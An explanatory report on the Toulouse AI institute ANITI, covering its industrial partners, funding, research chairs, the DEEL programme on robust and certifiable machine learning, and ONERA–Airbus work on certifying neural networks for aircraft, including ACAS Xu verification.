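# ANITI in Toulouse and its industrial partners: Airbus, Thales, Safran and others

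## The institute, its industrial partners and who pays

The Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI) is a public AI research institute in Toulouse, south-western France. In April 2019 the French state chose it as one of four "3IA" institutes, which are interdisciplinary centres for AI research and teaching. In May 2024 the state renewed its support and recognised ANITI as one of nine national AI clusters. The city's federation of universities and engineering schools, now named the Communauté d'universités et établissements (Comue) de Toulouse, runs the institute. Much of the research takes place in chairs, which are funded projects of about four years led by one or more named researchers. Integrative programmes bring several chairs and companies together to work on one field of application.

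Companies have been part of ANITI's plan from the beginning. They sit on the steering committee, lend engineers, pay doctoral students and bring problems they want solved. ANITI mentions them often, but how much they pay is hard to establish.

### An aerospace city and its certification problem

Airbus builds airliners in Toulouse. The French space agency CNES, the national aerospace laboratory ONERA, the aerospace engineering school ISAE-SUPAERO and the civil aviation school ENAC also work there. Aerospace Valley, the regional network of aerospace companies and laboratories, was directly involved in recruiting companies for the institute. In 2019, companies that wanted to join ANITI wrote to an Aerospace Valley e-mail address given in the launch brochure, Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées' *Artificial & Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute*.

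These organisations all find it difficult to get machine learning certified for use in aircraft. Good results in trials are not enough. Before certifying an aircraft, an aviation authority must accept evidence that it meets its safety requirements, software included. With conventional software, engineers write down what the program must do, trace each piece of code to a requirement and test it against that requirement. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from examples and stores it in thousands or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can point to the weights that fulfil a given requirement. A high score on test images is also weak evidence of how the network will handle an image unlike any of them. In its founding programme of April 2019, ANITI conceded that absolute guarantees are "particularly difficult if not impossible" for many machine-learning systems taken on their own.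 It proposed translating networks into logical form, so that researchers can verify them, and embedding them in larger systems alongside other models. ANITI called this combination hybrid AI, but since 2024 it has preferred the broader label of trustworthy AI.

### Who the partners are

In 2019 the university federation published a list of 52 partners in Université de Toulouse's ANITI, about half of them companies. They included Airbus, Thales, Latécoère and Liebherr from aerospace, and Continental, Renault and Actia from the car industry. Among the others were EDF, IBM, Siemens, several consultancies, a savings bank, the drug maker Pierre Fabre and the seed company Syngenta.

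The emphasis had changed six years later, when the cluster officially launched in July 2025. Comue de Toulouse's press release *Toulouse lance le Cluster IA ANITI* (2025) named Airbus, Thales and Safran as the large groups; the electricity grid operator RTE, CNES and the ocean forecaster Mercator Océan as public operators; and Linagora, Schaeffler and Duoverse as technology companies. It named only a selection of partners, so a company missing from the list has not necessarily left.

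Thales has been a partner from the start; it is on both lists and holds a seat on the steering committee. Safran, the engine and equipment maker, is only on the 2025 list, and it is unclear when it joined. Renault is missing from the 2025 list but has probably remained a partner. In *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, named Airbus, Alstom, RTE and Renault as ANITI's four private co-funders. It did not include Safran, although it named the company as a co-funder of three other clusters, one at Paris-Saclay, one in Rennes and one spanning Lorraine and Strasbourg.

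Continental no longer appears in ANITI's published lists of partners, and another German car supplier, Schaeffler, now does. Schaeffler may have inherited Continental's place. Continental spun off its powertrain business, which had operations in Toulouse, as Vitesco in 2021, and Schaeffler absorbed Vitesco in 2024. This connection is a guess, since the lists only name the partners.

Published counts of ANITI's partners vary. In 2022 ANITI counted 19 industrial partners in a "first circle" that pooled resources and results, and opened a second circle to newcomers. Université de Toulouse's *ANITI, pionnier dans l'IA de confiance, devient un cluster labellisé par l'État* (2024), which announced the cluster label, reported 35 industrial partners, plus 18 "strategic" ones. Six months later the institute's two directors, Gratton and Redon (2024), counted 40 in *Artificial And Natural Intelligence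 Toulouse Institute*. ANITI's current website mentions around twenty industrial partners, and its general overview gives the total, including academic bodies, as "+60" in one line and "around 50" in another.

Some of this is growth and some is loose editing, but the word "partner" is also ambiguous. In its *Appel à projets IA Cluster* (2023), ANR, the state research agency that handles the cluster money, told applicants that a partner in the strict sense belongs to the consortium, helps to define its strategy and takes part in its governance. A company can also contribute to one piece of work without being a partner, and its contribution still counts towards the private share of the budget. A list of members will therefore be shorter than a list of contributors. ANITI does not specify which it counts, so its totals are a poor measure of industrial commitment.

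### What a company does once it has joined

Companies influence ANITI most directly through seats on its steering committee. ANITI's *Members of the Steering Committee* lists 19 people, five of them from companies: one each from Airbus, Thales, Schaeffler and Linagora, and one from the software firm Synapse, who represents a local digital network. CNES and IRT Saint Exupéry, a technological research institute that the state and industry fund together, also have seats. Safran and Renault do not. Most of the other members come from universities, public laboratories and the regional council, so companies do not have the numbers to outvote the public side, though ANITI has not set out how the committee votes.

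ANITI describes its industrial chairs as research partnerships that academics and companies build together from the outset around a specific application. It expects the company to provide "substantial financial support" but does not define "substantial".

Integrative programmes are larger and bring several companies together. The cluster plan includes eight. In November 2024, Gratton and Redon presented three of them: DEEL, on machine learning for safety-critical systems; FOR, on generative AI for industrial processes; and a programme on simulation. They listed the other five as "to come".

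In the remaining forms of participation, companies provide people. A seconded engineer stays on the company's payroll and works part or full time in a joint research team. Gratton and Redon counted 50 of these engineers. They also counted 25 theses under CIFRE, a French scheme in which a company employs a doctoral student with a state subsidy and a public laboratory supervises the work. These engineers and students bring their employers' problems into the laboratory every day, which may shape research more than a committee that meets a few times a year. Because the companies employ them directly, much of what industry contributes never passes through ANITI's bank account.

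### The budget, and what is missing from it

In November 2024, Gratton and Redon forecast a budget of €90 million. This included €30 million from industry, €20 million from the ANR, €20 million from academic institutions, €10 million from the region and €10 million from other sources. They marked the industrial and regional amounts, €40 million in total, as targets.

In 2019 the Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées aimed for €100 million over four years, including €24 million from the Occitanie region and €4 million from the metropolitan authority, Toulouse Métropole. In May 2024 the Université de Toulouse put the total at €70 million, without a breakdown. The November total of €90 million is €20 million higher, which equals the sum of the regional and "other" items, so the May figure may leave them out. If the €90 million covers the five years for which the state funds the clusters,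 the plan comes to €18 million a year, compared with €25 million a year in 2019. The hoped-for regional contribution has fallen most, from €24 million to €10 million.

Under ANR rules, companies can contribute their €30 million to ANITI as staff time, equipment or cash, so not all of it is money the institute can spend. For a CIFRE thesis, the agency recommends a flat value of €200,000 over the three years. At that rate, ANITI's 25 theses are worth €5 million. If all 50 seconded engineers worked full time for five years and ANITI valued each at €100,000 a year (a figure assumed here for illustration), they would add €25 million, and industry would meet its whole target without transferring any money. The true mix must be different, because some engineers work part time and some companies do pay cash.

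The forecasts are also less firm than they appear. The ANR asked companies for a written commitment, in any form, covering three or four years, and let applicants extrapolate that support "reasonably" over the full length of the project, which was seven years at the time. Partner companies signed the financial annex only later, when the ANR drew up the contract.

Although ANITI emphasizes its industrial ties, the Cour des comptes put private co-funding for Toulouse at 20%, the lowest of the nine clusters and exactly the minimum that the state's call required. Grenoble reached 36%, Rennes 45%, and Paris-Saclay and Côte d'Azur more than 200%. The court found that private co-funding had exceeded expectations across the scheme.

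That ranking supports only limited conclusions, because the court did not state what total the percentages refer to. The ANR defined the private share as company contributions divided by the total cost of the project, and by that definition no cluster could reach 220%. Perhaps the court, or some of the clusters, divided by the state grant instead. For ANITI, 20% of the €20 million grant would be €4 million and 20% of a €90 million budget would be €18 million, both far below €30 million.

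These figures are all plans or valuations rather than records of money received. The closest available figure for past results is from another institute, Côte d'Azur, which valued its industrial collaborations for 2019 to 2023 at nearly €16 million, according to AEF info's *Clusters IA* (2024). That is also a valuation and may include work in kind. ANITI's budget documents contain no equivalent figure. Public money was also slow to arrive. By 30 June 2025 the state had committed all €360 million of the cluster programme and paid out €61 million, the Cour des comptes reported. For scale, the mathematician François Bachoc received €350,000 from ANITI for an individual chair in 2024 and 2025, according to his *Uncertainty Quantification for Physical and Artificial Intelligence systems*.

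### How industry entered the choice of topics

ANITI's founding programme of 2019 already included industrial needs. ANITI described its chairs as responding both to the "pull" of application problems and to the "push" of theory, and it graded each proposed chair as fundamental, intermediate or applied. One of the three programmes it eventually launched was about certifiable AI, and it gave aviation authorities as the reason. But the agenda was broad, with other chairs on the ethics of self-driving cars, AI and market competition, and law and accountability. ANITI also pointed out that an application of AI need not be industrial. The launch brochure grouped the chairs by programme and had no category for industrial ones.

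That category came with the call for new chairs in 2023. ANITI drew up the call with its academic and industrial partners and presented it on 10 February. On the morning of 10 March it held a three-hour meeting between companies and researchers who intended to apply. The deadline was 5 May, so candidates had eight weeks to adapt their proposals to what they had heard or find a company willing to support them. Companies therefore had access to applicants while proposals were taking shape, but the timetable is not evidence that any particular proposal changed as a result.

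An international jury judged the 51 proposals ANITI received, and companies did not make the final choice. Gratton and Redon report that the jury had 14 experts, two of whom reviewed each proposal in May 2023, and that the ranking followed in July and the final selection in April 2024.

Meanwhile the state was running its own competition for the cluster label. The criteria in ANR's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt IA Cluster* (2024) favoured projects that attracted private and local co-funding and whose research strategy took account of employers' needs, in order to strengthen or create industrial partnerships. The long list of criteria also included scientific excellence, teaching, international standing and environmental impact, so a project could not win on industrial appeal alone. The state published its call on 15 June 2023, six weeks after ANITI's deadline for chairs. Unless the criteria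 were known in advance, they cannot have prompted the chair proposals, but they were in force while ANITI assembled its programme and settled the final selection.

A committee of 16, led by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Antoine Bordes of the defence company Helsing, assessed the candidates for the state. One member, Juliette Mattioli, was a senior expert at Thales, an ANITI partner. The ANR barred anyone with a conflict of interest from reading or discussing the file concerned, but its account of the process does not list who withdrew from which file. Late in the competition, the state cut the total from €500 million to €360 million and the duration from seven years to five, so the candidates had to revise their plans.

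Nineteen chairs were awarded at ANITI, and six of them, a little under a third, were industrial. ANITI's website gives the total as 18, but its own breakdown adds up to 19, with eight individual, three synergy, six industrial and two international chairs. A synergy chair has up to four lead researchers from different disciplines. The number of active chairs has since changed, because Bachoc moved to Lille in 2025 and a larger ANITI chair absorbed the project.

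Gratton and Redon gave the six industrial themes as robustness, certification, planning and optimisation, energy networks, remote sensing, and continental and coastal waters. They did not attach companies to them, but for three of the six it is possible to do so:

- Robustness is very probably the chair on neural networks whose output can change only by a limited amount when the input changes. According to ANITI's *Objectives of the chair* for that project, Airbus, SNCF, Thales and Renault will lend engineers or fund CIFRE theses, and will supply test cases. An Airbus engineer is co-chair.
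- Certification is the subject of CertifEmbAI, the chair that ONERA and Airbus share.
- Energy networks corresponds to a project on safe operating conditions for power grids. In ANITI's *Objectives of the chair* for it, an RTE scientific adviser, Patrick Panciatici, is a principal investigator beside two CNRS researchers, Victor Magron and Jean-Bernard Lasserre.

The energy chair shows how hard it is to separate industry's agenda from the researchers' own. Lasserre was already in the 2019 programme, with a chair on polynomial optimisation, a mathematical technique that ANITI then intended for machine learning. RTE brought an optimisation problem, finding the best operating point of a power grid, but the mathematicians had their method before the energy chair existed.

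### The audit court's verdict on the first phase

In November 2025 the Cour des comptes reviewed the four 3IA institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Nice and Toulouse, as a group and did not grade ANITI separately. It credited them with more than a hundred industrial partnerships with leading companies, and with beginning to organise a field that France had not previously treated as a separate discipline. The number of partnerships does not show how large they were or what they produced.

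Start-ups are the only item for which a target can be compared with a result. In 2019 the Université de Toulouse expected ANITI to lead to the creation of around 100 start-ups by 2023. The Cour des comptes counted six start-up projects from the four institutes combined, three of which became companies. The definitions may differ, since ANITI's target included student ventures and companies founded by its industrial partners, but no plausible difference in definition would explain such a large gap.

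The Cour des comptes mainly criticised delays. An international jury chose the institutes in April 2019, but the state signed agreements with them only in the summer of 2020, and they did not start work in earnest until 2021. Their future funding then remained uncertain until the state turned them into clusters, after a process the court called long and erratic. Bridging money kept them running in the meantime. The court also said that the jury had paid more attention to the details of each project than to the strength of the institutions behind it. It warned that because the technology moved quickly and the institutes started slowly, their research directions "risked becoming obsolete". In Toulouse, at least, robustness and certification were both in the 2019 programme and became the subjects of industrial chairs five years later.

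## A shared research team for safety-critical machine learning: DEEL

DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) is a joint team of academics and company engineers who study machine learning for aircraft, trains and cars. It is now one of ANITI's integrative programmes, but it is older than the institute. According to IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project*, the idea dates from September 2017, when several industries wanted to use neural networks in critical systems but could not certify them. Two Quebec organisations, the aerospace research consortium CRIAQ and the data science institute IVADO, joined under a March 2018 agreement. Work began in France in September 2018 and in Quebec in May 2019.

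DEEL's partners joined ANITI before it was officially created. In February 2019, two months before the state chose its four institutes, the university federation behind the Toulouse bid signed a partnership with IRT Saint Exupéry. Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées' *Transports autonomes* (2019) named Airbus, Thales Avionics, Thales Alenia Space, Continental and Renault among the companies concerned. For its work on certification, ANITI therefore took in a programme that companies were already backing.

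### How the team works

IRT Saint Exupéry says DEEL imitates the research model of large technology companies, in which teams publish, release code and quickly put results to use. Researchers, data scientists and engineers from the partner companies work at the same site. The companies bring problems, which the team turns into "scientific challenges". The researchers have protected time to work on these, and the companies receive results as they appear.

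ANITI's *Theme 6* (2020), a set of slides, describes how DEEL's certification group was staffed. Airbus, its subsidiary Apsys, Continental, EDF, Renault, Safran, the consultancy Scalian, the railway company SNCF, Thales and the DGA, the French defence procurement agency, each lent engineers for 20% of their time. Members of the core team spent more than half their time on the project. A fifth of a working month is about four days, and the group met for two days a month, so meetings took up roughly half the time the lent engineers had for the project. Engineers with so little time can explain a problem and judge an answer, but the core team has to do most of the research.

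### Two budgets and what they produced

IRT Saint Exupéry reports that the first phase, from 2018 to 2023, had a budget of €30 million and 27 partners, 15 of them industrial. It also reports over 80 publications, eight software libraries (six of them open source) and more than 100 deliveries to industrial partners.

The €30 million probably covers both countries, since IRT Saint Exupéry (2021) gave that sum under the joint heading of DEEL France and DEEL Québec. In 2022 the AI news site ActuIA reported "more than 15 million euros" over five years, which may be the French part alone. For Quebec, Université Laval announced C$7.5 million in September 2020, out of an international total of C$40 million. At the exchange rate then (about C$1.55 to the euro), that is about €5 million out of €26 million, which leaves about €21 million for France. All of these figures are announced budgets, not actual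 spending.

The Quebec project had its own industrial funders: Thales, the flight-simulator maker CAE, Bombardier and Bell. The provincial government and the federal research council also contributed. *DEEL*, by Université Laval's Institute Intelligence and Data (IID), later put the total at C$6.7 million, slightly below the launch figure. The project's researchers worked on detecting whether pilots are alert, predicting when aircraft need maintenance and making aeronautical classifiers easier to interpret. IID counts more than 67 publications and 24 completed doctorates. Some of those publications may also be among the 80 that IRT Saint Exupéry counts, so the two figures can't safely be added together.

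The team's open-source libraries include Xplique, which helps engineers see what led a network to its output, and Influenciae, which traces an output back to the training examples that influenced it most. Among the others, Puncc attaches a margin of uncertainty to a prediction, Oodeel flags images unlike those in the training data, and Deel-Lip builds networks with limited sensitivity to changes in their input.

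A second French phase began in January 2024 and is due to last four years. It continues the work on explanation, bias, uncertainty and robustness, and extends it to text, both alone and combined with images. The Quebec project was due to end in December 2025, with a successor planned for 2026 to 2031.

### What the companies asked for

The clearest record of industry's requests is *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by DEEL's certification group. The group set out to identify what prevents certification and to give researchers precise problems. Of the 28 named contributors, 16 worked for companies: three each for Airbus and Thales, two each for Apsys, Continental, Safran and SNCF, and one each for Renault and Scalian. Six came from the DGA, four from IRT Saint Exupéry and two from ONERA. None was a university researcher, although several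 university researchers from Toulouse's mathematics and computer science laboratories belonged to the core team and joined the discussions. The reviewers included an employee of EASA, the European aviation regulator.

The group considered only systems that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It left out cybersecurity and said little about hardware. Even so, it found seven main obstacles, each with a list of open questions:

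- **Probabilistic assessment:** how to get from an error rate on a dataset to the probability of a failure in operation.
- **Resilience:** how to detect inputs outside the intended domain, and how to recover when the network malfunctions.
- **Specifiability:** how to find behaviour that the network picked up in training and that nobody specified.
- **Data quality and representativeness:** how to prove that a dataset represents the conditions of use.
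- **Explainability:** what an operator needs to know, and how much explanation certification requires.
- **Robustness:** which algorithms can withstand small or abnormal changes to their input.
- **Verifiability:** how to prove properties of large networks at an acceptable cost, and when to stop testing.

Conventional software testing is poorly suited to neural networks. Engineers normally check how much of a program's code their tests have executed. A neural network runs the same code for almost every image, so a single photograph can bring coverage to 100% and reveal almost nothing about the network's behaviour. Mathematical proof was also limited, because the available tools worked on small networks but did not scale to large ones.

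Delseny and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to move from "performance first" to "property first" by designing networks from the start to have a property that engineers can prove. DEEL's work on robustness is an example.

### From a safety need to a mathematical property

Altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can change an ordinary neural network's answer. An engineer who must justify a vision system to an authority wants to know how large a change the system can tolerate. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020) answered this question for networks that choose between two classes in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*.

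Such a network computes a number f(x) from an image x, and the sign of the number gives the class. Suppose that f is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output never changes by more than its input does:

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖ for any two images x and z.

The right-hand side is the Euclidean distance between the images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Suppose f(x) = 0.8. An altered image z would need an output of zero or less to receive the other class, so f would have to fall by at least 0.8. The output cannot fall by more than the distance between x and z, so no change smaller than 0.8 can flip the class, even one designed to do so. The engineer gets this guarantee from the output with no extra computation.

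The hard part is building a network for which the inequality holds. If the output can change K times as fast as the input, the guaranteed distance shrinks to |f(x)|/K, according to *LipNeXt* (2026), a study of very large networks of this kind. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of the field, notes that every feed-forward network made of standard layers, apart from attention layers, has some finite K. But computing K exactly is intractable for deep networks, and the easy estimate, multiplying the factors of all the layers, can be far too high to be useful. Ten layers with a factor of 2 each give 1,024, which cuts the guarantee of 0.8 to less than 0.001.

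Serrurier and colleagues constrained every layer to a factor of 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the factor is the largest singular value, the most that the matrix can stretch any input. Dividing the matrix by that value satisfies the inequality, but the matrix then shrinks inputs in other directions, and over many layers the network loses much of its ability to tell inputs apart. The researchers therefore used an algorithm that pushes all the singular values towards 1.

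They also changed what the network optimises in training. One term of their formula pushes the average outputs of the two classes apart, which increases the guaranteed distances. The other penalises images that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Both terms are necessary, because with the first alone the classifier did poorly even on a toy problem with two easily separable classes.

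Judging by the dates, the white paper did not prompt this work. The paper on 1-Lipschitz networks and the first version of the white paper both date from June 2020, and Serrurier and colleagues built on constrained networks that other researchers had published since 2017. Serrurier and Mamalet were also both involved in the certification group. The companies' need and the mathematicians' method seem to have developed side by side, much as they did in ANITI's chair on energy networks.

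### Testing the method

In one test, the network had to detect whether celebrities in photographs were wearing glasses. Serrurier and colleagues compared their 1-Lipschitz network with one that had undergone adversarial training, the usual defence, which trains a network on deliberately altered images. They then attacked 500 test images with several standard algorithms that search for changes that make the network answer wrongly. The table gives the share of correct answers and the size of the change, measured as a Euclidean length.

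| Attack | Size of change | Adversarial training | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.0% | 96.1% |
| FGSM | 5 | 83.0% | 64.0% |
| PGD | 5 | 61.4% | 69.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2 | 32.1% | 88.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 5 | 13.2% | 56.4% |

The 1-Lipschitz network was two points less accurate on unaltered images. It did clearly worse than the adversarially trained network under FGSM, the attack that Serrurier and colleagues say adversarial training was designed to resist, but far better under Carlini–Wagner. Its results also varied less between attacks, which matters to a certifier who cannot know which attack or disturbance the system will face.

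These results are empirical. For image networks, Serrurier and colleagues used a correction factor that they acknowledged was not a strict upper bound, so the exact guarantee in the 0.8 example does not fully apply to this test.

Later DEEL papers applied the method to harder tasks, and railway engineers led two of them. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) labelled every pixel of street scenes. Massena works for both SNCF and a Toulouse laboratory. They could guarantee that on average at least 81.8% of pixels would keep the correct label under any change to the image of length up to 0.1, and computing this took about 0.1 seconds per image. A rival method, which runs the network many times on noisy copies of the image, reached 83.1% but took about a minute. But a change of length 0.1 is tiny for an image of a million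 pixels. Spread evenly, it alters each colour value by about a seventieth of one brightness step.

In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) moved on to detecting objects, including runways seen from a landing aircraft. Lébé works for the train maker Alstom and IRT Saint Exupéry. On unaltered runway images, their detector scored 94.8 out of 100, against 95.1 for the ordinary version. Under an attack meant to hide the runway from the detector, theirs scored 47.7 and the ordinary version 16.0. This is a large improvement but still far from what a landing system needs. The detector also has no certificate, because the simple inequality does not cover how it draws boxes and discards duplicates.

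The second phase may run into a more basic limit. DEEL plans to extend its earlier results to text, but most current language models depend on standard attention layers, which are not Lipschitz. Lébé and colleagues call constraining these layers an open problem, so the extension will be difficult with this method.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A guaranteed distance of 0.8 covers only very small changes when they are spread across a whole image. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 values. If each runs from 0 to 1, a change of total length 0.8, spread evenly, alters each value by 0.0036, slightly less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Brightening the whole picture by 1% of the range gives a length of 2.2, which is outside the guarantee. The network may still answer correctly, but the inequality no longer proves that it will.

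The guarantee also covers only the stability of an output, not its correctness. If the network mistakes a road for a runway with an output of 0.8, the guarantee protects that mistake as well as it would protect a correct answer. An unfamiliar scene, such as a snow-covered airport when all the training images show summer, can also produce a large and confident output. Engineers need other tools to address these problems, such as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and evidence that the training data match the conditions of use.

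No property of f can fix a bad requirement, either. If the specification requires the network to detect runways but doesn't exclude closed ones, even a perfectly robust network will detect closed runways. 1-Lipschitz networks address robustness and part of verifiability, but not most of the other five obstacles in the white paper. Even the part they do address must be checked again on the aircraft's own computer. Delseny and colleagues warned that a property proved with 64-bit numbers might not hold after conversion to 16 bits.

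### Confiance.ai, and whether anyone uses the results

In 2021 the state launched Confiance.ai, a national programme on trustworthy AI in industry, with a budget that ActuIA put at €45 million over four years. Its 13 founders included IRT Saint Exupéry and four companies that had lent engineers to DEEL: Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales. ANITI signed a first agreement with the programme in 2021, on robustness and fairness, and later a broader one that added explainability, anomalies in data and embedded AI. ActuIA reported that Confiance.ai wanted access to ANITI's fundamental research, and that ANITI wanted more opportunities for research with industry.

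The two programmes overlap in subject but not much in purpose. DEEL mainly produces new methods, papers and libraries. Confiance.ai assembled a procedure for the whole engineering process, from collecting data to monitoring a system in service, with a catalogue of tools for each stage. It was also more specific about trials in companies. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) describes three:

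- Air Liquide improved software that counts gas bottles in rain, snow and darkness, and reached a precision above 98%.
- Renault evaluated a system that inspects welds, which its quality managers had been reluctant to use.
- Thales checked a detector of objects in aerial images, a step that IRT SystemX called necessary before industrial rollout.

Of these, only the bottle counter sounds close to everyday use.

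The public evidence on DEEL is more limited. IRT Saint Exupéry reports more than 100 deliveries to its partners, but it does not define a delivery, which could be a report, code or a trained model. It names no product that contains one. In Quebec, IID describes "practical applications" developed with the four companies, but says the next phase is meant to turn potential into "deployable solutions", which suggests that little was ready to deploy.

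This is not surprising in aviation. ANITI's 2020 slides described the existing certification standards as inapplicable to machine learning, so airlines could hardly have been flying with DEEL's networks by 2023. This explanation is weaker for factory inspection or maintenance planning, where a company can often use software without an authority's approval.

There is better evidence that companies valued the research. Industrial partners renewed their support for the second phase, and SNCF and Alstom have employees who can lead papers on the subject, which is itself a form of transfer. Companies may also be using more of the research than they disclose, because anyone can download the open-source libraries and a manufacturer does not have to announce that it has built one into a product.

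## Certifying neural networks for aircraft: the chair shared by ONERA and Airbus

ANITI's industrial chair on certification began in 2019 as an ordinary research chair called CertifAI. Claire Pagetti, who works on real-time systems and certification at ONERA, has led it from the start. ANITI's *New approaches for the certification of AI based systems in civil aeronautics* (2019) lists five members, none of them from a company. They already planned to propose certification objectives and to contribute to EUROCAE, the European body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment. Airbus engineer Adrien Gauffriau and several colleagues did, however, work with Pagetti in DEEL's certification group.

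ANITI later listed Gauffriau and Mélanie Ducoffe, also of Airbus, as senior collaborating researchers, along with Mohammed Belcaid of the engineering company CS Group. By November 2023 Gauffriau and Belcaid were on secondment to the chair, according to ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023). In the current chair, CertifEmbAI, Ducoffe and Gauffriau are principal investigators alongside Pagetti. The three co-chairs, Thomas Carle, Kevin Delmas and Jérémie Guiochet, work in public laboratories.

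ANITI lists contributions from three companies:

- **Airbus** provides staff and two CIFRE theses, both running from 2023 to 2026. Noémie Cohen is working on formal verification of machine-learning systems with very many inputs, and Anthony Faure-Gignoux on whether neural networks withstand failures of avionics equipment.
- **Airbus Helicopters** provides staff and plans a doctoral thesis on implementing machine learning to high-integrity standards.
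- **CS Group** plans a CIFRE thesis on fitting networks to their hardware.

ANITI gives no amounts, but at the state research agency's flat rate, the two Airbus theses are worth €400,000. Both students were already members of the old chair in November 2023, so this part of Airbus's contribution began before the state renewed ANITI's funding. The other two theses were still at the planning stage when ANITI drew up the list.

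### From training to flight

The chair works on four problems, starting with training. As in DEEL's "property first" approach, the chair wants to design training from the start around the need for proof and the limits of the aircraft's computer. For instance, a network is easier to deploy if it uses a type of convolution (the basic operation of most image networks) that the chip handles well, and some networks are much quicker to verify than others.

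The next step is to describe the finished network. One program trains it and saves it to a file, and another must read the file and perform exactly the same calculation. If the file format leaves a detail open, such as how to treat the edges of an image, the two programs can produce different results. The chair first worked with the NNEF format. Some members now contribute to a safety profile for ONNX, a widely used exchange format. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, by Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues, explains why the usual tools are inadequate. For the most critical aircraft software, developers must trace requirements to the executable code, but TensorFlow and PyTorch rely on proprietary or opaque modules to put a network on a chip.

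The third problem is showing that the network behaves safely. Ducoffe develops DECOMON, an open-source Airbus tool for proving properties of a network before a flight. An engineer supplies a network and a range for each input, and DECOMON calculates limits that the output cannot cross anywhere in those ranges. The simplest method passes the ranges through the network layer by layer, which gives valid limits that are often too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy an input x between 0 and 1, and the output is the difference between them. The output is always 0, but a method that treats the neurons separately uses only the fact that each lies between 0 and 1, so it puts the output between −1 and 1. It therefore cannot confirm that the network meets a requirement to keep the output below 0.5. Exact solvers avoid this error but take much longer. ANITI reported in 2023 that Airbus business units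 were using DECOMON, without saying for what.

Proofs made on the ground will not cover everything, so the chair also designs monitors that warn in flight when a network's output is unsafe to use. Its researchers judge a monitor by whether it catches the network's errors and whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. They think many monitors have the wrong target because they look for inputs unlike the training data. A network may correctly recognise an unusual picture of a dog but misidentify an ordinary picture of a cat, and such a monitor would reject the first answer and accept the second. One of the researchers' test cases is a drone that must find a safe emergency landing site in a city.

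The last problem is timing, because an authority needs a limit on how long a calculation can take in the worst case, not an average. ACETONE, the chair's code generator, turns a trained network into plain C code that an engineer can trace back to the network and a timing tool can analyse. For a small collision-avoidance network, the worst-case estimate was 6.1 million processor cycles with ACETONE and 36.8 million with Keras2C, another generator. Keras2C's code calls the layers indirectly, so the timing tool has to assume that every call goes to the slowest layer of its type. A third generator, a version of uTVM, came close to ACETONE on this network, with 6.8 million cycles, and had a lower estimate on a small image classifier, with 113 million against 166 million. ACETONE's advantage is therefore mostly traceability. The original tool produced sequential code, and *Extension of ACETONE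 C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026) adapts it to processors with several cores.

### ACAS Xu: compressing a table without losing its answers

The chair has tried most of these ideas on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, both speeds and the time until the two lose vertical separation. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. These advisories come from tables computed in advance.

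Each of these tables covers about 90 million situations, combining 10 values of time, 41 of distance, 39 of each angle and 12 of each speed, according to Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. For every situation, a table stores five costs, one for each advisory, and each previous advisory has its own table. At two bytes per cost, the five tables take up about 4.5 gigabytes. A recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory, according to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

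Researchers at Stanford proposed replacing the tables with 45 small neural networks. ANITI says this cuts the memory from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes. That is consistent with the size of the networks, which have six layers of 50 neurons each and together contain about 600,000 numbers, or 2.4 megabytes at four bytes per number. Christensen and colleagues attribute 122 megabytes to a Toulouse version with layers of the same width, which is hard to reconcile with this count but would also fit on the computer.

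A network only approximates the tables, though, and a wrong advisory could turn a drone towards the other aircraft. Verification researchers usually check these networks against ten safety properties, which *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) turned into 186 tests. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues thought ten properties too few for certification. Because the tables are part of an accepted standard, the researchers treated them as the requirement and set out to show where the networks give the same advice as the tables.

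To do this, they divided the possible situations into boxes whose corners are table entries. With both speeds fixed and no time left before the loss of vertical separation, there are 304,000 boxes. If the speeds can vary, each speed falls into one of 11 intervals, and the number of boxes rises to 304,000 × 11 × 11, or about 36.8 million. For each box, a solver works out every advisory the network could give inside it. The proof succeeds if the table allows all of them there. Damour and colleagues used a fast approximate solver first, then sent the undecided boxes to exact ones.

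ANITI's 2023 results compare networks trained in different ways:

| Networks | Time, fixed speeds | Boxes proved | Time, variable speeds | Boxes proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 days | 84% | more than a year | – |
| Adversarial training | 17 hours | 94% | 29 days | 93.4% |
| Deel-Lip | 26 minutes | 92% | 3 days | 92.9% |

With fixed speeds, verifying the networks built with DEEL's Deel-Lip library took about 1/280 of the time needed for the original networks, and more of the boxes passed. With variable speeds, the Deel-Lip networks were about ten times faster to verify than the adversarially trained networks, with a loss of half a percentage point. This is good evidence that DEEL's mathematics helps with certification and that the choice of training method can determine whether a proof is feasible.

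The designers treat any box without a proof as unsafe, even though the network may be right there. They keep the original table entries for those boxes in a "safety net". In flight, a checking module finds which box the drone is in. If that box is in the safety net, the system uses the table entry, and otherwise it uses the network. Christensen and colleagues report safety nets of only 162 and 39 kilobytes for the two best Toulouse configurations with fixed speeds.

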